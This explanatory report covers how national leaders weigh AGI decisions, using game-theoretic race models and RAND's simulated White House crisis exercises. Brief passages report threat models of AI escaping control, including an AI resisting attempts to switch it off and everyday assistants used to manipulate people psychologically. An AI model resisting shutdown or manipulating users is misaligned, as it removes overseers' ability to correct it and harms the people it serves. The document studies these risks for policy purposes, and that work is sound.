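# How national leaders decide about artificial general intelligence in the economy, the military and culture

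## What national leaders decide about AGI, and what presses on them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could replace human thinking in most or all of the tasks that matter to an economy or an army. People disagree about whether any such system exists, but governments already make large decisions in expectation of it, such as paying for data centres, banning the sale of certain chips and opening talks with rivals. These decisions tend to fall to a president or prime minister because the technology affects economic growth, military power and how citizens live, and a choice that helps one of these can harm another.

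### Definitions, and the missing test

Mitre and Predd, analysts at the American research organisation RAND, use a similar definition in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, and add that the threshold is unknown and "potentially unknowable". *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) sorts rival definitions by the work at which a machine must equal people: research on AI itself, scientific research in general, all cognitive work, or all work, including physical work. It suggests that AI might pass these milestones in that order, with experts disagreeing throughout about whether AGI had arrived. Superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability in nearly all fields, has no firmer test. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so an American official who uses the phrase may just mean the models already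 on sale.

The lack of a test became a practical problem that same month, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Astra's scores did not settle the matter, because they depended on the software connecting the model to the test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved the model's reasoning between steps.

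A leader who hears such a claim has to respond, even if the response is to wait. If the claim is false and the government acts on it, it may waste a great deal of money or frighten a rival into reacting. If the claim is true and the government waits for proof, it loses months that someone else can use. The people best placed to judge the claim also tend to have a financial stake in the answer (Huang's company sells the chips, and Brockman's sells the model). The right response also depends on which definition of AGI the claimant is using. A system that could run AI research but could not do a clerk's job would be urgent for a defence minister but much less so for a labour minister. For the same reason, the parties to a treaty that took effect "when AGI arrives" could not agree on its start date.

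By December 2026 the best models had done things no person had managed, but they still failed at some things people find easy. In November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Two organisations that work on proof-checking software certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also solves extremely hard problems, but the newsletter writer Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found it poor at working out what its user wanted. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range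 of 1.3 to 3 times, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best researchers and no AI. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of that in 2027 somewhat below half. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts imply. For AGI that can do most cognitive work, Negele and colleagues, writing a year earlier, thought 2030 to 2040 plausible and an earlier date possible, and they cite a 2023 study that combined formal models and got a median date in the 2080s.

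### Five kinds of decision

A government can speed up AGI development by providing money, land, permits or power stations. It can restrict development or use, for instance by requiring tests before release or by slowing automation to protect jobs. It can adopt AI at home, in ministries, firms and the armed forces. It can deny the technology to others, usually through export controls (legal limits on supplying goods, software or technical access to foreigners) and in extreme cases through sabotage. It can also bargain with rivals over limits, with allies over access, and with AI companies over terms.

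These choices interfere with one another. American controls keep the most advanced chipmaking tools from China, and Negele and colleagues report that Beijing has responded by supporting its own chip industry. A state racing to develop AGI may also shorten the testing it would otherwise require. Most discussion of an AGI race focuses more on invention than adoption, perhaps wrongly. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that the ability to adopt a technology has historically mattered more in military innovation than making the breakthrough. If that holds for AGI, a country without a leading developer still has serious decisions to make.

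### Growth, armies and daily life

The supply of human labour limits economic growth. Machines that did every job more cheaply than people would remove that limit, and leaders face economic pressure because a country with such machines could outgrow rivals without them. Estimates of the gain vary widely. Negele and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add a total of 1.1 to 1.6 per cent to output over ten years, and forecasters who expect growth well above 10 per cent a year.

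The same substitution would reduce tax revenue. Many governments raise much of their money from income tax and social contributions on wages. If income moves from workers to the owners of chips and models, those receipts fall just when displaced workers need help, and some of the owners will be in another country. A leader can slow automation to prevent this, but would lose some of the growth. For now, the clearest sign of change is heavier use. According to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, weekly requests to its large reasoning models per active business user rose 3.5 times between April and November 2026, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4 times. This is a company's count of its own customers' requests, and it doesn't measure how much more those customers produced.

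Military pressure comes mainly from fear of a rival's lead. If AI could do the work of weapons laboratories at many times human speed, the country that had it might field a new weapon before an enemy had time to adapt. This is the usual argument that AGI would bring a large first-mover advantage, meaning an extra benefit for whoever reaches it first. Some writers draw a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991, when a technologically superior coalition overwhelmed the world's fourth-largest army with few losses. Critics answer that Iraq's army also suffered from poor training, command and morale. Negele and colleagues concede that weapons have rarely overturned a military balance by themselves, so a leader who counts on one doing so is betting against most of the historical record. The speed of operations is another source of pressure. AI in early warning and nuclear command could give a president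 a better picture of an attack but less time to consider it. A president who expects the other side to decide at machine speed has a reason to delegate more to machines as well.

The cultural pressure comes through ordinary conversations with AI assistants. If most of a population asks the same few assistants about history, faith, a quarrel at home or a child's schoolwork, the companies that train them have a large say in what a normal answer sounds like and in which languages it reads well. A change to one model alters the advice in every household that uses it. A government may see a foreign assistant as interference in education or religion, and may want to steer a domestic one. Negele and colleagues raise a darker possibility, that somebody uses everyday assistants to manipulate people psychologically.

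Leaders' decisions about AGI also affect the standing of human work, which matters because people get more from their work than pay. International Business Times reported in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the mathematician James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, was "super excited" by the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that AI had produced it. He also noted that no human yet fully understood it. Translators and teachers, who have less security than he does, may come to feel something similar. Growth and firepower can be measured, but losses of this sort have no agreed measure, so they are likely to influence a leader's decision through conviction or fear of a backlash.

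### What a leader cannot command

National leaders lack information more than any other resource. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to reach their November estimate, and Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence, saying competitors could have used it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explained that outside evaluators get only as much access as company policy allows. The companies also keep stronger models in-house than they sell. Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone do not clearly show a general acceleration, whereas the internal ones do. A head of government whose advisers test only publicly sold models therefore sees an earlier stage of the technology.

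This reflects governments' dependence on companies to develop AI, whereas governments built the atomic bomb themselves. Mitre says one of the main difficulties is that government is not developing AI. A president who wants a capability, or wants one withheld, must buy it, persuade companies or compel them, and compulsion needs a legal basis that a company can contest in court. A president also doesn't write the rules alone. In the United States, requirements for independent audits are emerging from state laws, White House agreements and arguments in Congress at the same time.

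Leaders also have to consider the people who keep them in office. An elected leader has to think about voters whose jobs are at risk and voters whose savings are in AI companies. China's leader faces no general election but needs the support of the party's upper ranks. Negele and colleagues cite a record of a Politburo meeting under Xi Jinping that took up AGI as early as April 2023. Allies can also limit a leader's decisions. The US effort to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China relies on the cooperation of the Netherlands, where ASML makes them.

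Finally, physical supply limits what leaders can do. The computing power used to train the leading models has grown about fivefold a year. One projection in Negele and colleagues is that AI data centres will need 68 gigawatts worldwide by 2027, slightly more than Poland's total generating capacity. Companies have revived nuclear plants and run data centres on mobile gas generators to keep building. Even by decree, a government cannot get a power station or a chip factory built in a few months, so one that starts late will have to choose among other countries' offers for some years.

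### Rivals abroad and supporters at home

Mitre and his colleague Joel Predd sorted the security side of all this into five problems in February 2025, and Mitre took them to the Senate the following month:

1. AGI might suddenly give one state a decisive "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim could not strike back in kind.
2. It might shift the balance of power more broadly as armed forces adopt it, for instance by favouring those who search over those who hide, or large numbers over precision.
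3. It might coach people without expertise through the steps of developing dangerous weapons. Knowing how to build such a weapon is still a long way from building it, though other technologies are lowering that barrier.
4. It might act with enough independence to count as an actor in its own right, at worst resisting attempts to switch it off.
5. The pursuit of AGI might itself cause instability, since states will respond to what they believe about a rival's progress and intentions, whether or not they are right.

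Mitre has also warned that progress on one problem can make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). A government that hurries to forestall a rival's wonder weapon, for example, has less time to make sure it can control its own system.

The fifth problem is an example of the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Robert Jervis gave the classic analysis in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978). He argued that two governments that want only safety can still arm against each other, and that the danger depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether observers can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. The danger is greatest when attack has the advantage and the preparations look alike.

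Offensive and defensive uses of AGI are plainly hard to tell apart, because a data centre that trains a model for hospitals could train one for cyberattacks, and the building looks the same from a satellite. The evidence on whether AGI favours attack or defence is much weaker. Negele and colleagues found analysts divided over whether advanced AI would, on balance, steady or upset relations between armed rivals. Jervis's analysis also implies some remedies, chiefly defences that threaten nobody and ways to let a rival see what one is doing.

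Jervis mostly treats each state as a single player. In "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics" (1988), Robert Putnam described a leader who negotiates abroad as playing at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with the legislators, parties and interest groups whose consent the deal needs. He called the range of agreements that supporters at home would accept the "win-set". Two countries can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap. A narrow win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature will accept nothing more, but if both sides have narrow win-sets, there may be no deal at all. A leader may also sign in good faith and then fail to deliver, which Putnam called involuntary defection. With AGI, the companies that own the models are among the domestic groups whose consent a deal needs. An American president who promised China a limit on training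 would need the developers to comply and Beijing to believe that they had.

### Questions for each decision

It helps to ask the same questions about each decision when comparing one made in Washington with one made in Beijing or in a country that buys its AI from abroad. Was the decision made by the leader, an official with delegated powers, or a company whose choice the government then accepted? What else could the decision-maker have done, what did they know at the time, and how long did they have? Which economic, military or cultural pressures appear in the record of the decision, as distinct from the speech announcing it? Which laws, suppliers, allies or supporters narrowed the choice? What happened afterwards, including any unintended effects?

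## The race to AGI as a game between two countries

The security dilemma doesn't specify how large the prize must be, or how small the danger, before racing becomes the sensible choice. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) look for that threshold with a model simple enough to work through by hand. They mostly have the United States and China in mind.

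### The payoffs

Two countries each choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline path to AGI and an accelerated one, which is faster because it takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country will reach AGI first. That country receives a benefit A, which covers everything it expects to gain from building and using AGI. The other receives B, the benefit of adopting AGI once it exists.

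If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the dangers of haste, such as loss of control of the system, its misuse to make weapons, or war between great powers. The table gives one country's expected payoff in each case.

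| | Rival stays on baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country stays on baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival stays on the baseline, the gain from accelerating is the bottom entry in that column minus the top one, or (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. Here 0.5 − x is how much accelerating raises the chance of winning, and A − B is how much better it is to come first than second. Accelerating is the better choice if their product exceeds c.

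If the rival accelerates, the same subtraction gives (0.5 − x)(A − B), which does not contain c. As long as coming first is worth more than coming second, the country's best response is to accelerate too.

If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. If c is greater, they are in a coordination game, in which each country does best by matching the other's choice. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its own choice alone.

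For example, let A be 100, B be 40 and x be 0.3, in arbitrary units. The gain in winning chances is 0.2 and the gap between first and second is 60, so the threshold is 0.2 × 60 = 12.

| Outcome for one country | c = 5 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| It accelerates alone | 77 | 62 |
| Both hold back | 70 | 70 |
| Both accelerate | 65 | 50 |
| It holds back alone | 53 | 38 |

When c is 5, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 77 rather than 70 if the rival holds back, and 65 rather than 53 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 65 each, although each would get 70 if both held back. When c is 20, a country does better by doing what it expects its rival to do. If the rival holds back, it gets 70 by holding back and 62 by racing. If the rival races, it gets 50 by racing and 38 by holding back.

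Leaders still need a good deal of trust to hold back in the coordination game. Abraham and colleagues don't calculate how much, but it can be worked out from the example. Holding back gains c − 12 if the rival also holds back and loses 12 if the rival races, so it is worth doing when the probability that the rival holds back exceeds 12/c. That threshold is 20 per cent when c is 60, 60 per cent when c is 20, and 92 per cent when c is 13. A leader who thinks the danger of haste only slightly outweighs the appeal of the prize therefore has to be almost certain that the rival will hold back.

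Nobody can tell which game two countries are playing just by observing that they race. They may race because they think the danger is small, or because they both think it is large but distrust each other. To end the race in a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, whereas in a coordination game each side mainly needs assurance that the other will hold back. This is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification (ways for one state to check that another is keeping an agreement).

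### Why a leader who expects a race joins it

If a leader is sure that the rival will race, c no longer affects the decision, because the country faces the danger whether or not it races too. Holding back would only cut its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.3, a loss of 12 in the example. This reasoning holds however bad the danger is, but it assumes that a second hurried programme adds nothing to the danger created by the first.

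Abraham and colleagues mention relaxing this assumption as an extension but don't work it out, so the next step is an addition to their model. Suppose a second racer adds a cost d, so that mutual acceleration yields 0.5A + 0.5B − c − d. The gain from racing against a rival who is also racing is now (0.5 − x)(A − B) − d. Racing stops being the best reply once d exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 12 in the example.

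The outcome depends on c. With c at 5 and d at 15, a country gets 50 if both accelerate and 53 if it alone holds back. Each country wants to race only if the other doesn't, as in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. This is unsafe because each government has a reason to commit to racing early and publicly, so that the other has to give way. With c at 20 and d still at 15, those payoffs fall to 35 and 38, and holding back is best whatever the rival does.

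The value of d is probably above zero, because two hurried programmes create two chances of an accident and a close race leaves both sides less time for testing. A positive d can also come from assumptions close to the model's own. Suppose that only a hurriedly built AGI is dangerous, and only if it arrives first. A country that holds back alone still wins with probability x, and in that case the danger never materialises. If x is 0.3, restraint then becomes the best reply to a racing rival once c exceeds 40. Nobody has measured d well enough to know whether it is large enough to matter.

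Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar limit in a more elaborate model. Two firms can change their speed of development at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α and its rival's capability lowers it at rate β. The authors then summarise the danger in one number, the effective hazard, which leads to three cases:

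- Below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms racing is an equilibrium, and two firms level with safety research cannot sustain permanent restraint if each responds only to the current state of the race.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't.

In one example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead can slow to the pace of safety research until its rival draws level. If the rival never stops racing, this earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, against 0.3448 for racing on, so the firm races. Once the hazard passes 1, slowing down for a while is more profitable than racing on, even against such a rival.

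The leader can do this because its own progress determines the danger. Until the follower catches up, slowing down makes both safer, which a country in the RAND model can never achieve alone. Fudenberg and Koh write about profit-seeking firms, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Their game has no lasting prize for finishing first. A president who believes in such a prize gives up more by slowing down, so the result is less reassuring for countries than for companies.

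### Why restraint gets harder as AGI approaches

Governments revise their AI policies every year, so a model in which each country chooses only once describes them poorly. Abraham and colleagues also give a version in which the countries choose again in every round. In each round, there is a probability p that AGI doesn't arrive, in which case both countries receive an interim benefit from ordinary AI progress and continue to the next round. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives, the payoffs in the first table apply, and the game ends.

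If both hold back, each earns C in a round without AGI. If both accelerate, each earns D. A country that accelerates alone earns F and leaves its rival with E. Suppose first that each country picks one path for good. Mutual restraint is then stable if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

When the one-off game is a prisoner's dilemma, the left side is positive. Restraint then requires C to exceed F, meaning that steady development earns more in the meantime than racing ahead alone. That might be true if hurried products kept failing, but it is a strong assumption.

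Retaliation makes restraint easier to sustain. Under what game theorists call a grim trigger, both sides hold back until one of them cheats, and from then on both accelerate permanently. After rearranging, the condition becomes

c + (p/(1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

In the earlier example with c at 5, suppose C is 4, D is 3, F is 6 and E is 2. The interim figures are invented for illustration.

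| Chance of AGI in each round | Keep to restraint | Cheat once, then race for good |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 146 | 125.5 |
| 20 per cent | 86 | 81.8 |
| 50 per cent | 74 | 75.5 |

Restraint is clearly the better choice when AGI is remote, but cheating is better once the chance that AGI arrives in the next round exceeds about 39 per cent. As AGI approaches, a country that cheats has fewer future rounds in which it could be punished, and the round in which it cheats is more likely to decide the race. If AGI is certain to arrive in the next round, the condition for restraint is the same as in the one-off game, that c must exceed 12.

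A constant p is a simplification, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, and a rising chance of AGI probably makes an agreement less stable than the table suggests. If both governments can see that their agreement will break down near the end, each has less to lose by breaking it earlier. Forecasts themselves therefore affect the outcome. A leader who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues do, is closer to the bottom of the table than one who expects AGI in the late 2030s, and the two leaders will disagree about whether an agreement is worth keeping.

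The calculation also assumes that a country notices cheating after one round. If cheating went unnoticed for three rounds, it would yield 88.7 even with the chance of AGI at 20 per cent, more than the 86 from restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar result for models that a firm keeps in-house before release. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a larger lead, and over a middle range of hazard, restraint can be sustained only if the delay is short enough. This is a practical difficulty for any agreement that relies on watching public releases.

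### How much safety to give up

In the RAND model, a country either accelerates or doesn't. An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), lets competitors choose how much safety to give up. Each of n teams has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its skill minus its safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

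If no team knows anybody's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. When μ is 1, the best possible skill counts for as much as abandoning every precaution. Two bitter enemies (e = 1) then each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, it is 80 per cent. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, the chance of disaster drops to zero, because neither team cares enough about winning to take the risk. Enmity plays much the same role here as the gap between A and B in the RAND model, and a government may find it easier to change enmity than to change the technology.

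Surprisingly, the chance of disaster for the two enemies rises from one half to two thirds if every team knows every other team's skill. The better team gives up just enough safety to stay ahead, which is nearly all of it if the other team is close behind. This is a problem for proposals for more openness between governments. Part of the answer is that knowing a rival's capability is different from knowing whether it is keeping a promise, though an inspector who checks the promise will also learn a lot about the capability. The teams in this model also choose only once and cannot react to what they see later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, competitors can react, and quicker disclosure helps them show restraint. Openness is therefore more useful early, while there is still time to respond, than in the last months of a close race.

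### The "suicide region"

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about those last months. He studies a country's decision whether to deploy an AGI that might be unsafe. The country that deploys first takes all or nearly all of the value if the AGI works, but both countries suffer the same ruin if it fails.

Some invented numbers illustrate his formulas. Suppose that deployment costs 10, that a working AGI is worth 50, and that the AGI has an 80 per cent chance of working and otherwise ruins both countries, at a loss of 200 each. The country that deploys expects to gain 40 from success, lose 40 from the chance of ruin and spend 10 on deployment, for a total of −10. The country that waits while its rival deploys expects −40. A government that is sure its rival will deploy would therefore rather deploy first, even at an expected loss.

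Tan calls the range of values where this happens the suicide region. In the example it runs from 12.5, where going first becomes better than coming second, to 62.5, where deployment becomes worthwhile in itself. If the loss from ruin is 400 instead of 200, the upper end rises to 112.5. The lower end doesn't move, because both countries suffer the ruin equally whoever deploys, so its size doesn't affect whether going first is better than coming second. A worse catastrophe thus enlarges the range in which countries deploy against their own interest. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that refrains from striking stays safe and a more destructive war gives it more reason to refrain.

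This is consistent with the RAND result that a large enough c makes restraint stable, because the two models compare different choices. Tan compares deploying first with having the rival deploy first, which corresponds to the right-hand column of the first table in this section, where c also cancels. If neither country deploys, each gets zero, which is better than −10. A country in the suicide region that trusted its rival to wait would therefore wait too. Tan acknowledges that the RAND model covers a choice made before the race begins, while his covers a race already under way, in which the other side accelerates by default.

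There is some reason to take that default seriously. If the value of AGI keeps rising, it will eventually pass 62.5, and from then on deployment is worthwhile despite the risk of ruin. Each country can foresee that the other will deploy at that point and would like to deploy slightly earlier, which gives the other a reason to deploy earlier still. Progress on safety reduces the expected ruin, but it also makes deployment look worthwhile sooner.

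Tan also points out that American and Chinese AI development sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe. This fits his theory, but it fits other explanations equally well, such as that the governments heard the warnings and didn't believe them.

### Whether racing defeats itself

Other critics accept the premises of the argument for racing and object to its conclusion. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, address proposals for a crash American programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. Those proposals assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and argue that they make a race disastrous for the country that enters it:

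1. A rival that expects permanent military defeat has a reason to attack before the project is finished, so a race risks a war between nuclear powers.
2. The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved so fast that others couldn't keep up, and such a jump leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. Losing control of something that can defeat any army would also be as bad an accident as one can imagine.
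3. A system that can overpower foreign states can overpower domestic opponents. The few people in charge of it could stage a coup, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game, in which each would hold back if it believed the other would. In the RAND model's terms, they say that anyone who believes A is very large must also believe c is very large.

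That argument is persuasive but incomplete, because a decisive advantage also widens the gap between A and B. The result depends on which side of the inequality grows faster, and the arithmetic supports Katzke and Futerman fairly well. Since x lies between zero and one half, (0.5 − x)(A − B) can never exceed half the gap, and when x is 0.3 it is a fifth of the gap. In that case, if a disaster would be about as bad as coming second, restraint is stable once haste raises the chance of disaster by roughly 20 percentage points. If a disaster would be much worse than coming second, a smaller increase is enough. Somebody who thinks that haste adds 2 points, and that a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as extinction, can still conclude that the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

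Katzke and Futerman's view of verification depends on the same numbers. They say that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect, because a state would cheat only if it suspected the other of cheating. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead. On those figures it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would do the same, which is a demanding standard for inspectors to meet. If it put its own risk at 50 per cent, it would need to be only slightly more than 50 per cent sure.

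Countries may find it easier to check on each other's work on superintelligence than on AI in general. The largest projects need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so hospitals and banks don't already rely on it. Katzke and Futerman concede that checking could become harder if developers learn to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power.

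Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes the other side more likely to race. The one-off RAND model leaves this out because each country chooses without seeing what the other does. If a rival always copied a country's choice, that country could choose only between mutual restraint, with a payoff of 70, and mutual acceleration, with a payoff of 65, so restraint would be better even with c at 5. Real governments see much of what their rivals build, but late and incompletely, so their position lies between these two cases.

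### Unequal countries and unequal beliefs

Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as identical, although the United States and China are not. Other models suggest that a country with a lead can be more cautious. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows the others' skill, the top team's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so it takes no precautions when tied and full precautions once its lead is large enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's restrained equilibrium, the firm in front may pause, but the one behind always races until it catches up.

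In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind were pushed towards unsafe moves. In each round, people chose between a safe move, worth one step, and an unsafe one, worth one and a half steps with a risk of a setback. The player with the most steps won a bonus of 100 points. Each round otherwise paid at most 2.4 points, so the bonus was nearly all that mattered. People playing for small sums are a weak guide to heads of government, but the result agrees with the models. It also means that a country can make a race more dangerous by pulling ahead, if its rival's recklessness increases more than its own caution does.

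Differing beliefs can prevent mutual restraint even between equals. If one government puts c at 5 and the other at 20, the first will race whatever the other does. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but it can predict that the first will race, so it races too and expects 50 instead of the 70 it might have had. Persuading only the more worried government that AGI is dangerous does not prevent the race, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise a shared assessment of the risks.

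A government that believes it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to race. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", the expected harm that a government thinks it prevents by reaching AGI before a less careful rival. In the earlier example, suppose a president gives the country's own AGI an 80 per cent chance of working and the rival's 70 per cent. By the president's estimate, going first lowers the chance of ruin by ten percentage points. Since ruin is a loss of 200, that reduction is worth 20, which is more than the deployment cost of 10. The president would then rather go first even if AGI had no economic value. Because fear of catastrophe becomes a reason to hurry, an accident that frightened both sides could speed them up. Tan therefore doubts that a limited disaster would halt a race unless governments used the shock to change the rewards and penalties.

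### Companies and domestic politics

The RAND model also assumes that governments guide what their companies do. In the United States, at least, those companies race one another as well as China. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides a developer's incentive to race into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest with rivals. A treaty with Beijing would ease an American company's contest with Chinese developers, but not its impatience for revenue or its fear of American competitors.

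A national leader's payoff isn't the same as the country's either. With c at 20, a country whose rival holds back does better by 8 if it holds back too. If racing brought the leader a domestic benefit worth 10, perhaps from investors and from workers on data-centre projects, then accelerating alone would give the leader 72, compared with 70 from mutual restraint. The leader would be in a prisoner's dilemma while the country was in a coordination game. A public backlash against AI would lower the leader's payoff from racing. Pressures like these narrow or widen what Putnam called the win-set.

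The third danger that Katzke and Futerman describe is that winning the race would concentrate power at home. This would harm citizens, but a ruler who expected to hold that power might see it as a benefit.

### More racers, more winners

A game between two countries has too few players to describe the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey by Baum that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most could never have led the field, but if any hurried project creates a shared danger, the least cautious serious competitor can set the level of risk for everybody. Trust is also harder to build among more players. If four rivals are each 85 per cent likely to hold back, independently of one another, the chance that all four will is only about half.

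Countries would have little reason to race if the one that came second could adopt AGI quickly and cheaply, because B would then be close to A. They would have no reason to race to be first if B exceeded A, which could happen if the second country learned from the first one's mistakes. Governments could also agree to share the gains. If the winner in the example transferred 20 to the loser, A would be 80 and B would be 60. The threshold would fall from 12 to 4, and with c at 5 the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game.

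Tan recommends this kind of sharing, together with a deposit that a developer would forfeit by deploying AGI without a safety certificate. In the suicide-region example, the loser would have to receive about 44 per cent of AGI's value to keep both countries from deploying earlier than would be best for the two together. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) objects that such schemes need enforcement and that no authority above states exists to provide it. It proposes a voluntary fund instead, which participants would finance from the gains of the race and spend partly on faster safety research. But if AGI does bring a decisive advantage, the losers would be relying on a payment from a country that nobody could compel to pay.

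## Simulated White House meetings on an AGI crisis

To use these models, a president would have to know how large the prize is and how dangerous it would be to rush. Nobody knows either, so in a crisis the president would rely on advisers who were partly guessing. RAND studies how such advisers might reason by running its "Day After AGI" exercises, two-hour simulated White House meetings in which officials, former officials and researchers respond to an invented AI emergency.

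### How a meeting works

The exercises imitate the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council. The National Security Advisor chairs this committee, and its members include the secretaries of state, defence and the treasury. It prepares recommendations for the president, who doesn't attend.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. RAND gives all its reports on these exercises that title. Ten to 16 people take part, and they need no preparation. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the others play members of the committee. They speak for the interests of their assigned post but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

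An expert briefs the group on the crisis, using invented intelligence reports and public information. The participants ask questions, discuss what the United States should aim for, consider options their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend one to the president. In a second turn, they learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse, and advise again. The facilitator then asks them to look back at their first recommendation. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done to prevent the crisis. Each story is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

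RAND adapted the format from its earlier "The Day After ..." exercises. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, its researchers used these to study nuclear proliferation before applying them to attacks on information systems. The case for using them again is that nobody knows what form AGI's effects will take. Smith and colleagues doubt that the US government can deal with those effects mainly through rules made in advance, and expect policy to develop through a series of crises. They therefore want to learn beforehand what advisers will need to judge, which capabilities they will lack, and which plans, or "playbooks", they will need to have ready.

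### Who takes part

After RAND published its first report on the exercises in October 2025, Rich Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours. That is about 13 people per meeting. On its web page *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND now claims hundreds of simulations, whose players include business leaders, academics and foreign partners. The four scenarios discussed below account for 26 runs.

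The make-up of the groups varied. The four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario had 50 participants: seven current or former principals, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In one run, all 11 participants were current or former officials. In another, only one of the 12 was, and nine were junior analysts. General statements about what "participants" wanted therefore cover both former deputy secretaries and people early in a research career.

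RAND first looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy. It then added people from other security agencies, people who had shown an interest in AI, and people its own AI experts recommended. Presidents choose cabinet members for reasons other than their involvement with AI, so a real meeting might include several people who had never thought about AI agents before.

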